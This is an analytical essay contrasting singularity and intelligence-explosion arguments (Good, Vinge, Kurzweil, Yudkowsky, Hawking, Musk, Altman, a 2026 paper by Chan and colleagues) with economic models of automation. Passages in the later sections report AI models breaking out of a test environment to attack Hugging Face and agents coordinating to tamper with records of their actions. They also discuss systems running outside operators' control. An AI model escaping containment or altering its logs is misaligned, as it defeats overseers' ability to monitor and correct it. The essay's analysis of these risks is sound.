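# Tipping-point and singularity arguments about artificial intelligence, and how they differ from claims about automation

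## Three kinds of claim about what AI will change

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that do mental work, such as translating, writing software or reading X-rays. Some people who study its effects expect it to change the economy roughly as electricity or the computer did. Others, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, have warned of a break with the past, after which people might no longer be able to control events. The two expectations rest on different arguments, and different evidence would count for or against them. This section starts with three claims and an example of each.

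The automation claim, the most familiar of the three, is that AI will take over tasks that people do, changing jobs, wages and output within an economy that otherwise works as before. For example, an accounting firm might buy software to draft tax returns. Each return would then take fewer hours, so the firm would cut its price, win more clients, lay off some clerks and hire a few people to check the software's work. The clerks who lost their jobs might suffer badly, but earlier machines have had similar effects, and the firm could hire clerks again if the vendor withdrew the software.

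A different claim is that AI will push some part of society past a tipping point, meaning a threshold past which a system moves by its own dynamics to a different state. Suppose that AI does the routine work on which young lawyers learn their trade. Firms then hire fewer juniors, and some years later there are fewer senior lawyers to teach. Clients have more reason to rely on the AI, and firms have less reason to train anybody. Beyond some point the decline goes on even if the AI stops improving. Switching the AI off would not bring the profession back either, because hardly anyone would be left to teach it. Scientists use the word hysteresis for this property: undoing the cause of a change does not undo the change. (The lawyers are an illustration and not a forecast.)

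The last claim is that AI systems might do part or all of the work of building better AI systems, which would then do that work better. This is called recursive self-improvement, and it might make progress too fast for anyone to predict or control. If research ran at ten times its present pace, the field would make twenty years' worth of progress at today's rate while a parliament spent two years writing a law about AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) takes this possibility seriously. Its more than twenty authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a Romanian news report, HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, the paper uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven speed-up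 that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

### Loops, thresholds and growth

In a feedback loop, the output of a process becomes its input. When a microphone is too close to a loudspeaker, for example, it picks up a sound, the speaker plays it louder, and the microphone picks up the louder sound, until the speaker howls. Each pass through the loop takes time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) calculates that if the microphone and speaker were thirty metres apart, the volume would rise in steps of about a tenth of a second. Loops in AI research also have steps, some of which may last months or years.

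The howl starts only if the sound comes back from each trip round the loop stronger than before, so a small difference in the strength of the returning sound can decide whether it fades or grows. If each trip leaves the sound at nine tenths of its previous strength, only about a third of it is left after ten trips. If each trip raises it to eleven tenths, it is about two and a half times as strong after ten trips. After a hundred trips, which take about ten seconds, it would be nearly fourteen thousand times as strong if the amplifier did not reach its limit first.

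That is a threshold, but crossing it has no lasting effect, because the howl stops when someone turns the amplifier down. A chair tipped back on two legs behaves differently. If you let go before the balance point, it drops back onto four legs. Past that point it falls without any further push, and taking your hand away does not bring it back up. Some arguments about AI depend only on a feedback loop like the microphone's, while others also require the change to last after its cause is removed, as the chair's fall does. Evidence of a strong feedback loop does not show that its results would be permanent.

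Loops also produce different shapes of growth. Growth is linear when a quantity gains the same amount in every period, exponential when it gains the same percentage, and super-exponential when that percentage keeps rising. The three series below all start at 100. The last follows Ord's example, in which monthly growth is 10%, then 20%, then 30% and so on.

| Month | Linear (+10 a month) | Exponential (+10% a month) | Super-exponential (+10%, +20%, +30% ...) |
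|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 132 |
| 4 | 140 | 146 | 240 |
| 8 | 180 | 214 | 1,764 |
| 12 | 220 | 314 | 30,974 |

The two series are identical after one month, and after two they could still be hard to tell apart in noisy measurements. After a year the super-exponential series is about a hundred times as high as the exponential one, but it remains finite in every month. Some other equations have solutions that go to infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Ord gives the 10, 20, 30 pattern to show that rising growth rates do not prove there will be such a singularity. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, since those who use such equations generally think the model stops matching reality before that date.

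The shape of a progress curve also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo, the usual rating for players. But Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, as Ord points out, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. An upward bend in a chart of AI progress is therefore weak evidence of an explosion unless someone gives a reason to prefer the chart's scale.

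### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Worries about runaway technology are older than most of AI. In his 1955 Fortune essay *Can we survive technology*, the mathematician John von Neumann described a "rapidly maturing crisis", which he attributed to a world that had become too small and too poorly organised for its technical progress. In *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir written after von Neumann's death, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live as they had.

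Later writers usually credit von Neumann with the phrase, but it may have been Ulam's own, because his sentence only summarises the conversation and has no quotation marks. The sentence also does not mention intelligent machines.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that far surpassed people at all such work would design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but they did not.

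The term "technological singularity" became popular mainly through *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge meant the point at which greater-than-human intelligence arrives and "our models must be discarded". He saw four ways to get there: intelligent computers, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

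Vinge also described what he would expect to see if he were wrong. Engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, so hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s. The world would have some very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence. People would probably look back on the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. His paper treats automation as a symptom of the approaching singularity, with machines replacing people in increasingly high-level jobs until the old predictions of technological unemployment come true. The same job losses could therefore fit either an ordinary automation claim or the early stages of a singularity.

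The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and its effects so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He placed it around 2045, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed*. His argument relied less on the first superhuman machine than on a long trend. He estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so a century of progress at the pace of the early 2000s would take only about twenty-five years. He expected information technology to advance even faster, with its growth rate also increasing over time.

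Kurzweil's "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon turns explosive, is misleading because an exponential curve rises by the same proportion in every period. The apparent bend moves when the chart's scale changes. If the trend is exponential, there is no mathematical reason to treat the middle of this century as a turning point. A turning point would have to come from something else, such as machines becoming able to do the research.

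### Three meanings of "singularity"

Kurzweil presented von Neumann, Good and Vinge as forerunners of one idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, objected to blending ideas in this way in a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He sorted people who use the word "singularity" into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

The school of accelerating change, to which he assigned Kurzweil, holds that technology helps produce more technology and so speeds up, which makes the recent past a poor guide to the future. In its strong form, the school also holds that technical change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when particular inventions will arrive.

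Vinge's school is named the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours would make the future different in kind from anything technology has brought so far. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, since one would have to be at least as intelligent as such a mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where it would move, one would have to play at its level. But a spectator who could not guess any of its moves might still have correctly predicted that it would win, so the example gives the strong claim only limited support.

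The intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky associated with Good and with himself, is a claim about a feedback loop. Human intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that improves on human intelligence feeds back into its own source. The strong version adds that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. This is the same threshold as in the microphone example, though Yudkowsky compares it to a chain of nuclear fissions. In this version, the process produces minds far beyond the human level before it meets physical limits.

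Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might predict the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which holds that such forecasts are impossible. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because progress would speed up once the researchers themselves worked at the speed of transistors.

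Each idea could also be true with the other two false. Technology could go on accelerating without ever producing a superhuman mind, in which case, Vinge thought, we would get a glut of technical riches and no singularity. Slow research could produce a single superhuman machine that never improves itself, and people would still struggle to foresee what it would do. Or a feedback loop could start after decades of stagnation, run fast for a while, and then stall not far above human ability, leaving a world that might be quite easy to understand. Ord lists several reasons why an explosion might stop early, including a shortage of training data and limits built into the AI that started it.

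Yudkowsky also called the enhancement of intelligence "a classic tipping point", because smarter minds are better at making themselves smarter. His use of the term shows how easily the vocabulary gets mixed up. His reasoning describes a feedback loop and, in the strong version, a threshold. Showing that the result would be a different and lasting state of the world, as with the fallen chair, requires a further argument about what the resulting AI systems do and whether people could reverse it.

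### Three senses of "discontinuous"

Much of the dispute over these ideas is about whether AI progress will be "discontinuous", but people do not always mean the same thing by the word.

Sometimes they mean a jump above the trend. The exponential series in the table stands at 146 in month four. If it jumped overnight to 214, its value for month eight, it would gain four months of progress at once. It could then go on growing by 10% a month, as before, but anyone who had to respond to the new systems would have four fewer months to prepare.

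A change in the law of growth is harder to spot, because each step can look normal. Monthly growth of 10% might rise to 11% and then to 12%. In the explosion Ord sketches, human researchers set the pace at first, and progress is exponential. As AI takes over more of the research, the growth rate climbs until it settles at a much faster exponential driven by machines alone. Progress eventually flattens as it nears some ceiling. The curve need not break anywhere along that path. The tenfold speed-up in the parliament example is a milder case, since the curve keeps its shape and events only happen sooner, though Ord thinks that could be dangerous enough.

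Others mean a move to another stable state, which can be slow. The law firms in the earlier example might take thirty years to lose their ability to train lawyers, while AI progress stayed on trend. Vinge, in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), allowed for a "soft takeoff", in which AI would take years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People might keep arguing about exactly when it had begun and ended. He contrasted it with a "hard takeoff", which would be over in a very short time.

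Kurzweil wrote that from a mathematical perspective there is "no discontinuity, no rupture" in the curve, but he still expected technology to transform human life irreversibly. A critic can rebut the claim that there was a jump by showing that AI test scores have stayed on trend. To rebut Kurzweil, the critic would have to show either that the change will not come or that people could go back.

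## What Hawking, Musk and others argued

Most people know the singularity argument from a few short statements by famous people rather than from Good or Vinge. Some explain how AI could bring about a break with the past, while others only warn of one or announce that it has begun. Critics can check an explanation step by step, but they can do little with a bare warning except trust or doubt the speaker.

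### Hawking's mechanism

Hawking's fullest early statement is *Stephen Hawking*, an article published in The Independent in May 2014. He wrote it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, while *Transcendence*, a film about superhuman AI, was in cinemas. The four distinguished three periods. In the near term, armies might use weapons that choose their own targets. In the medium term, AI might bring the economy "both great wealth and great dislocation", which is an automation claim. They saw a possible "explosive transition", in which machines of superhuman intelligence repeatedly improve their own design, only further ahead. They credited Good with this idea and Vinge with the name "singularity".

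They supported their claim by pointing out that no law of physics prevents particles from being arranged so that they compute better than a human brain. That is a good reason to think superhuman machines are possible, but it is not evidence about how fast such a machine could improve itself, or whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last. They were suitably modest, calling the transition possible without giving a date or a probability.

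They then asked readers to imagine a message from a superior alien civilisation, announcing that it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that nobody would simply tell the aliens to call when they got here and promise to leave the lights on, yet the world was treating AI more or less that way. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes did serious research on the risks. The comparison is about preparation, so it does not depend on a feedback loop. But it assumes that the aliens are certainly coming and that we know roughly when, and nobody knows either about superhuman AI. Unlike the aliens, AI is built by people, so they have more influence over what arrives and less excuse for neglecting it.

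In December 2014 the BBC asked Hawking about the new version of the system he used to speak, which contained a simple form of AI. In his answer, reported in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said full AI would "take off on its own" and keep improving its own design at an "ever increasing rate". He argued that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete and would be superseded.

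The phrase "ever increasing rate" fits both exponential and super-exponential growth, because in both a quantity gains more each year than the year before. His second sentence compares AI with evolution, but this is a weak test of whether people could keep up. Human societies adapt mainly by learning, inventing and making laws, which are all much faster than evolution. To show that people would fall behind, one has to show that AI would improve faster than societies can adapt in these ways.

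In the same BBC report, Rollo Carpenter, who created the chat program Cleverbot, replied that he believed people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time", though he expected full AI within a few decades. He also said nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help, ignore or destroy us. He therefore disagreed with Hawking more about how likely and urgent the danger was than about whether it was possible. A news item by Royston Ingram of Imperial College London named the college's Murray Shanahan as one of many academics with a less pessimistic outlook. The item offered a video of Shanahan introducing AI, but its text did not give his reasons.

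In *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in 2018 after his death, Hawking stated the condition for an explosion more exactly. AI would have to become better than people at designing AI, so that it could improve itself without their help. He thought computers would probably overtake human intelligence within the next hundred years if they kept doubling in speed and memory every eighteen months. He also repeated Carpenter's view, without naming him, and wrote that he was "not so sure" of it.

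Hawking makes a separate point in the book's best-known passage on AI, where he writes that the danger "isn't malice, but competence" (quoted in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens*, 2018). Someone building a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without hating ants, and a superintelligent AI might treat people the same way if its goals did not match theirs. Hawking had already given this answer to a question on Reddit, and the answer appears in the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015).

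The anthill argument does not depend on machines improving themselves. An AI that engineers built over fifty years could be just as indifferent to people. A feedback loop would leave less time to notice and correct the mismatch in goals.

Hawking also applied the idea of a self-improvement loop to people. According to the World Economic Forum, he expected some people to edit their genes and become a race of self-designing beings who improved themselves at an ever-increasing rate. Unimproved humans would then die out or become unimportant. If he was right, slow biological evolution does not permanently limit what people can do, although people born with edited genes would still take years to grow up.

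### Musk's warnings of 2014 and 2017

In October 2014, an audience member at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) symposium asked Musk whether he planned to enter the field of AI. Musk said that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, it was probably AI, and that he was increasingly inclined to want national and international oversight. He compared AI development to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon he summons. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* quotes his answer in full.

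Musk warned about losing control of AI, but he did not explain how it would happen. He did not mention machines that improve themselves, or claim that events would move fast. The suggestion of speed came from a reporter, Kedmey (2014), who described a technology that "could quickly spin out of its inventors' control" in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*.

Musk argued at more length in July 2017, at a meeting of US state governors. When Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs, Musk began by calling AI a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation, according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. He contrasted this with car accidents and faulty drugs, which harm some people but not society as a whole. He turned to jobs only later, and did not explain how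 the two dangers were connected.

Most of his answer concerned regulation. Governments usually set up a regulator only after bad things have happened, the public has protested and many years have passed. With AI, he said, that would be too late. He also said companies would not slow down by themselves, because a company that held back would lose to a competitor that did not. Someone would have to make all of them pause together.

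Musk's most developed argument is about competition, and it would apply equally to companies racing to sell a dangerous chemical. He did not explain why a late response to AI would be useless. It would be useless if the harm were very sudden or permanent, but he did not argue that the harm would be either.

Musk also called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" (Morris, 2017). Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, criticized the remark, according to Fortune (2017).

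Several researchers replied to Musk within days in Scharping (2017), *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. Scharping supplied the missing mechanism, writing that AI might one day improve itself and start a feedback loop that took it far beyond human abilities. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called Musk's worry a distraction from AI's effects on jobs and weapons, and told readers to separate science from science fiction. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales had surveyed 300 leading AI researchers, most of whom expected machines as smart as humans to take at least another fifty years. Walsh thought safety researchers would have found the right safeguards by then, but he wanted governments to regulate the "stupid AI" of the day, including biased algorithms and autonomous weapons. The author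 Martin Ford considered Musk's concerns legitimate but probably thirty to fifty years early, and feared that restrictions would make the United States lose its race with China.

Walsh and Ford disputed when superhuman AI would arrive, but not that it was possible. A distant date is a good reason to deal with other problems first, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because people would still have to recognise when the danger was getting close and have enough time left to act. Walsh's confidence also depended on safety research finishing before superhuman AI arrived, and Hawking and his co-authors had complained that such research was lacking.

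### Announcements that it has begun

In June 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman wrote more cautiously that researchers were using AI tools to build better AI, which was not the same as a system updating its own code with complete autonomy. He called this use of AI tools "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

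He described other loops too. The money that AI earns pays for more data centres to run it. If people built the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, those robots might mine ore, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots and chips. These loops could continue even if software research stalled, but only as fast as mining and construction allowed. The loop in research could be much faster, and he wrote that progress would obviously be quite different if AI allowed a decade's worth of research in a year or a month.

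Altman nevertheless expected people to cope. He argued that progress looks vertical to those looking ahead and flat to those looking back, but is "one smooth curve". This is true of an exponential curve, for the same reason that Kurzweil's "knee" is an illusion. But smoothness offers little reassurance, because a curve that doubles every week is as smooth as one that doubles every decade. Whether people can adapt depends on how long a doubling takes and what it changes.

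The essay's optimism also has a condition. Altman trusted society to learn from its mistakes, but only after researchers had solved the alignment problem, meaning they could reliably get AI systems to pursue what people really want over the long term. Only then would he make superintelligence cheap and widely available. This order makes most sense if some alignment failures would be too severe to learn from. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the essay's tone, complaining that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it clearly would not be.

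According to the Italian news agency LaPresse, Musk said on a podcast in January 2026 that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he called "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". His AI company xAI closed a $20 billion funding round around the same time. As evidence, he said that AI was growing exponentially because of better algorithms, chips and data. He also promised "an incredible future of abundance for everyone". In 2017 he had feared that people would respond too late, but he now welcomed the change.

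Exponential growth can stop when its inputs run out, so it does not show that there is no way back. Musk also used the term "event horizon" differently from Vinge's school. He chose it because nothing that crosses a black hole's horizon gets back out, while Vinge's school borrowed it because nobody can see past that horizon.

Some weeks later Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity" in Moltbook, a social network where AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their owners, posted messages. Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, cautioned that people may have written or prompted some of the most sensational posts. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had also worked for Musk at Tesla, thought that a network of agents this large was unprecedented and hard to predict. He doubted that the agents were coordinating against people, but he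 did see a "computer security nightmare". Even if the agents wrote the posts without human prompting, this would not show that they were building better AI.

Altman went further in July 2026, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Musk posted that he agreed. A few days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman also said that no single moment stood out as the tipping point, but that this was a decisive period in which "the curve can go one way or another", according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. He saw a choice between liberty and "AI authoritarianism", in which one model or one company would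 come to dominate. He therefore seems to think superintelligence is certain to arrive, but that its control is still undecided.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported a reply from Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group. Jackson argued that AI escaping its test environment and people losing control of it would be part of the singularity, but that the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. He saw no sign of that at Hugging Face. The models were trying to complete a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

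Riemer and Peter (2026), two academics at the University of Sydney, made a more technical objection in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They argued that a singularity requires AI that improves itself and exceeds human intelligence, and that present systems do neither. A model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, do not change while people use it. The model that broke into Hugging Face was therefore identical afterwards. To make it smarter, people would have to start another training run. Riemer and Peter also rejected the idea of a single scale of intelligence on which machines could overtake us, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

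The weights are fixed, but this does not break the loop that Good described, because a model with fixed weights can still write the code that trains its successor. Riemer and Peter accept that models help in this way, so their case depends on the work that people still do in each round. Their point about the ladder is strong against loose talk of machines "surpassing" us. It is weaker against the loop, which would require AI to be good at AI research even if it stayed bad at many other things.

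Other reactions were just as divided. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had said in May that humanity stood in the foothills of the singularity, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dismissed such talk as speculation, according to a Romanian report, Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quoted a commentator named Szczerba, who granted that a gentler change might be under way but saw no runaway cycle and no "point of no return". The disagreement is hard to settle because the speakers use "singularity" so loosely. If the singularity can begin while people remain in control and daily life looks normal, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted of Altman's version, almost any new ability could count as a sign of it.

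### The argument in six steps

The statements overlap enough to combine them into one argument:

1. AI systems become able to do the research and engineering that improves AI.
2. They build successors that are better at this work than they are.
3. The gains outrun diminishing returns: each round of improvement helps more than the growing difficulty of the next one hinders, so progress speeds up.
4. The resulting change outpaces the ability of people and institutions to respond.
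5. The outcome, or an important part of it, cannot be undone.
6. People must therefore put safeguards in place before the process gets going.

No speaker defended every step. The table sets out what each said about them, with Musk's earlier warnings separate from his later announcements.

| Step | Hawking, 2014–2018 | Musk, 2014 and 2017 | Musk, 2026 | Altman, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does AI research | States it as a condition | Silent | Silent | Says it has begun in "larval" form |
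| Better successors | Asserts it | Silent | Silent | Expects it |
| Gains outrun diminishing returns | Assumes it | Silent | Claims exponential growth | Assumes it |
| Change outpaces response | Yes, because evolution is slow | Yes, because regulation is slow | Silent | No, people will adapt |
| No way back | Implies it | Implies it ("too late") | Asserts it and welcomes it | Unclear |
| Safeguards first | Wants research early | Wants regulation early | Silent | Wants alignment solved first |

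The call for early safeguards rests most directly on the claims about speed and permanence. People could repair their mistakes after a fast change if it were reversible, and they would have time to change course before a permanent one if it were slow. The feedback loop is one reason to expect speed. Musk did not use the loop in his 2017 speech, so his argument about regulators would stand even if an intelligence explosion were impossible. That impossibility would undercut Hawking's argument in his BBC interview, but not his anthill analogy. Altman needs the loop to say that a takeoff has started, but he could be right about that and still see no emergency.

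A chain of likely steps can lead to an unlikely conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first five steps has a 70% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is then about 17%. At 90% per step, it would be 59%. Safeguards can be worth having at much lower odds, as fire insurance is, but that depends on their drawbacks. Ford's worry about China concerned one such drawback. Judging the odds requires evidence for each step, which the celebrity statements rarely include.

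### The version of September 2026

Chan and colleagues come closest to supplying it. Chan's co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They avoid the word "singularity". Their intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less, does not require infinite growth, an AI with a will of its own or a future that nobody can predict.

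Chan and colleagues concentrate on explosions driven by software alone. Better chips usually take years to design, manufacture and install, while a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they act like a larger research workforce, which then produces systems that enlarge it further. Older technologies also had feedback loops, since better chips run better tools for designing chips. They think the difference may lie in how much of the work AI would do. As AI takes over more research tasks from people, each advance in software speeds up a larger share of the research.

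The authors hedge this claim at almost every stage. They name four possible obstacles: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as long training runs. Limited evidence suggests that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion. The evidence on computing power is mixed, and the constraint from data differs widely between fields. The authors have indirect evidence about tasks that resist automation and no direct evidence about slow processes. They add that any acceleration must eventually end because AI will reach computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how far off those are.

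They also state that the productivity gains from automating AI research "have not yet reached the threshold" at which the feedback loop could sustain an explosion, although newer systems are probably approaching it. Pachocki, Altman's chief scientist, co-signed the paper two months after Altman declared that we were in the singularity. The two statements may be compatible, because Altman's use of "singularity" commits him to so little, but only the paper's claim could be checked against measurements.

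Such hedges are easily lost in retelling. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) wrote that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, where the authors wrote "could". Later in the article, Olson reported that the authors considered an explosion far from certain.

Chan and colleagues give a better reason than Hawking did to think that people might fall behind. AI may speed up some threats more than the defences against them. For example, it could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Chan and colleagues also fear that people who do less of the research will lose the chance and the skill to notice faults in AI systems. They cite the Hugging Face attack, in which roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated and tried to tamper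 with the records of their actions.

Their remaining fear is that a state or company with a sudden lead could escape the checks others place on it. Hawking and his co-authors had treated who controls AI as a short-term question and whether anyone can control it as a long-term one. In the 2026 paper, both questions arise at the same time.

The paper lists reasons for doubt here too. AI might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so in general. Experiments, supply chains and regulation might hold back its effects on the world, and AI might also speed up research on safety. The paper gives less attention to permanence than to speed. It mentions outcomes that would be hard to reverse, such as networks of AI systems that keep running outside their operators' control and, at the extreme, human extinction, but it attaches no probabilities to them.

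Chan and colleagues make three requests of policymakers, all of them urgent in their view because normal lawmaking would be too slow once an explosion had started:

- **See what is happening.** Governments should consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast progress is and what goes wrong. They could also place independent inspectors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.
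- **Be able to steer and slow it.** Options include safety conditions for continuing, limits on how far abilities may rise within a given period, ways to pause particular work in data centres, and international agreements that each side can verify.
- **Prepare to adapt.** Governments should draw up emergency plans, learn to use AI safely in their own work, build defences against misuse and protect the checks on their own power.

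The authors do not ask for an immediate halt to AI research. They warn that governments could abuse powers to slow it, for instance by holding back every company except a favourite, and that delay would postpone benefits such as new medical cures. They want governments to detect the onset of an intelligence explosion, but they concede in a note that defining one precisely enough to measure is "tricky", and they leave the definition to future work. A law that takes effect at the onset would need that definition.

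## How ordinary claims about automation work

Most economists who study AI and jobs ask which tasks machines will take over, how much money this will save and what the displaced workers will do next. They don't use feedback loops or thresholds. Automation claims are not always mild, since forecasts of this kind range from hardly any effect over ten years to mass unemployment within five.

### Displaced hours, lower prices and new tasks

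In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a list of tasks, each done by either workers or capital (machines and software). Automation moves a task from workers to capital. How this changes jobs and wages depends on three effects, illustrated below with invented numbers for the accounting firm.

Suppose a tax return takes ten hours of staff time at $40 an hour, so it costs the firm $400. New software costs $30 a return and fills in the forms, which used to take staff three hours. The firm now spends $310 per return, and the displacement effect is the drop in staff time from ten hours to seven.

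Whether anyone loses a job depends partly on the productivity effect of lower costs. If the firm passes on the whole saving, its price falls by about 22%, and it needs about 43% more returns to keep all its staff busy. It probably won't get them, because most people need only one tax return a year. But each client now has $90 to spend elsewhere, such as at restaurants or dentists, and those businesses may hire.

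This second effect depends on how much money the software saves. If it cost $115 a return instead of $30, the firm would still cut three hours of work, but each client would save only $5. Mediocre automation can therefore be worse for workers than excellent automation, because it displaces as many of them and creates less demand for their work elsewhere.

Workers' share of the money falls in either case. Staff received all $400 before the software arrived, and afterwards they receive $280 of $310, or about 90%. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation always lowers labour's share of the value produced, but total wages can still rise if output grows enough.

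The third effect, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect, pushes labour's share back up. It occurs when new tasks appear that people do better or more cheaply than machines. For example, somebody has to check the software's returns, and the firm might start selling pension advice that its staff never had time to give.

The model does not guarantee that new tasks will arrive fast enough. When Acemoglu and Restrepo applied it to US industry data, they attributed the slower employment growth of the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. The claim that technology has always created new jobs describes an average over a long history that includes some bad decades.

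### Multiplying the share by the saving

Economists often use Hulten's theorem to estimate how a saving in one part of the economy affects the whole. The gain is that part's share of the economy multiplied by the saving. If tax preparation makes up 1% of the economy and becomes 20% cheaper, the economy can produce what it did before with about 0.2% fewer resources. The rule is most reliable for small changes, because large ones alter the shares.

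Acemoglu (2025) applies this rule to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024. He estimates that over ten years AI will affect about 4.6% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and cut the cost of those tasks by an average of 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a ten-year gain of about 0.66% in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined), or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

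Some critics quote a slightly higher ceiling, 0.71%, from an earlier draft whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu thought even this might be too high. The early studies measured tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while many later gains would have to come from harder tasks, where good decisions depend on context and success has no clear measure. In June 2026 he still expected a gain of only about 0.55% over ten years, according to Lichtenberg (2026). He put the increase in GDP at 1% to 1.5%, which is larger mainly because it includes the effect of extra investment.

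The French economists Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, accepted the formula and disputed the numbers that went into it. They split each of Acemoglu's two factors into two more:

| Input | Acemoglu's 2024 draft | Aghion and Bunel's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks where using AI would pay | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | 40% |
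| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 57% | 57% |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **about 0.7%** | **about 6.8%** |

The tenfold gap comes from multiplying three moderate differences. Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure is three times Acemoglu's, their share of profitable uses is about twice his, and their estimated saving is about one and a half times his.

Acemoglu's 23% looks like the weakest number in the table. It comes from a study of computer vision alone, at the prices of the time, and using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will get no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel raised it to 50% by assuming that computing costs would keep falling by 22% a year. Their exposure figure is more doubtful. It comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, which found far more exposure than two studies of tasks had. It also measures a share of tasks, which they assumed would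 be similar to the share of GDP. Their estimate of the saving includes an experiment in which programmers worked about 56% more productively with AI. Acemoglu had left that experiment out because it tested a single, narrowly defined task.

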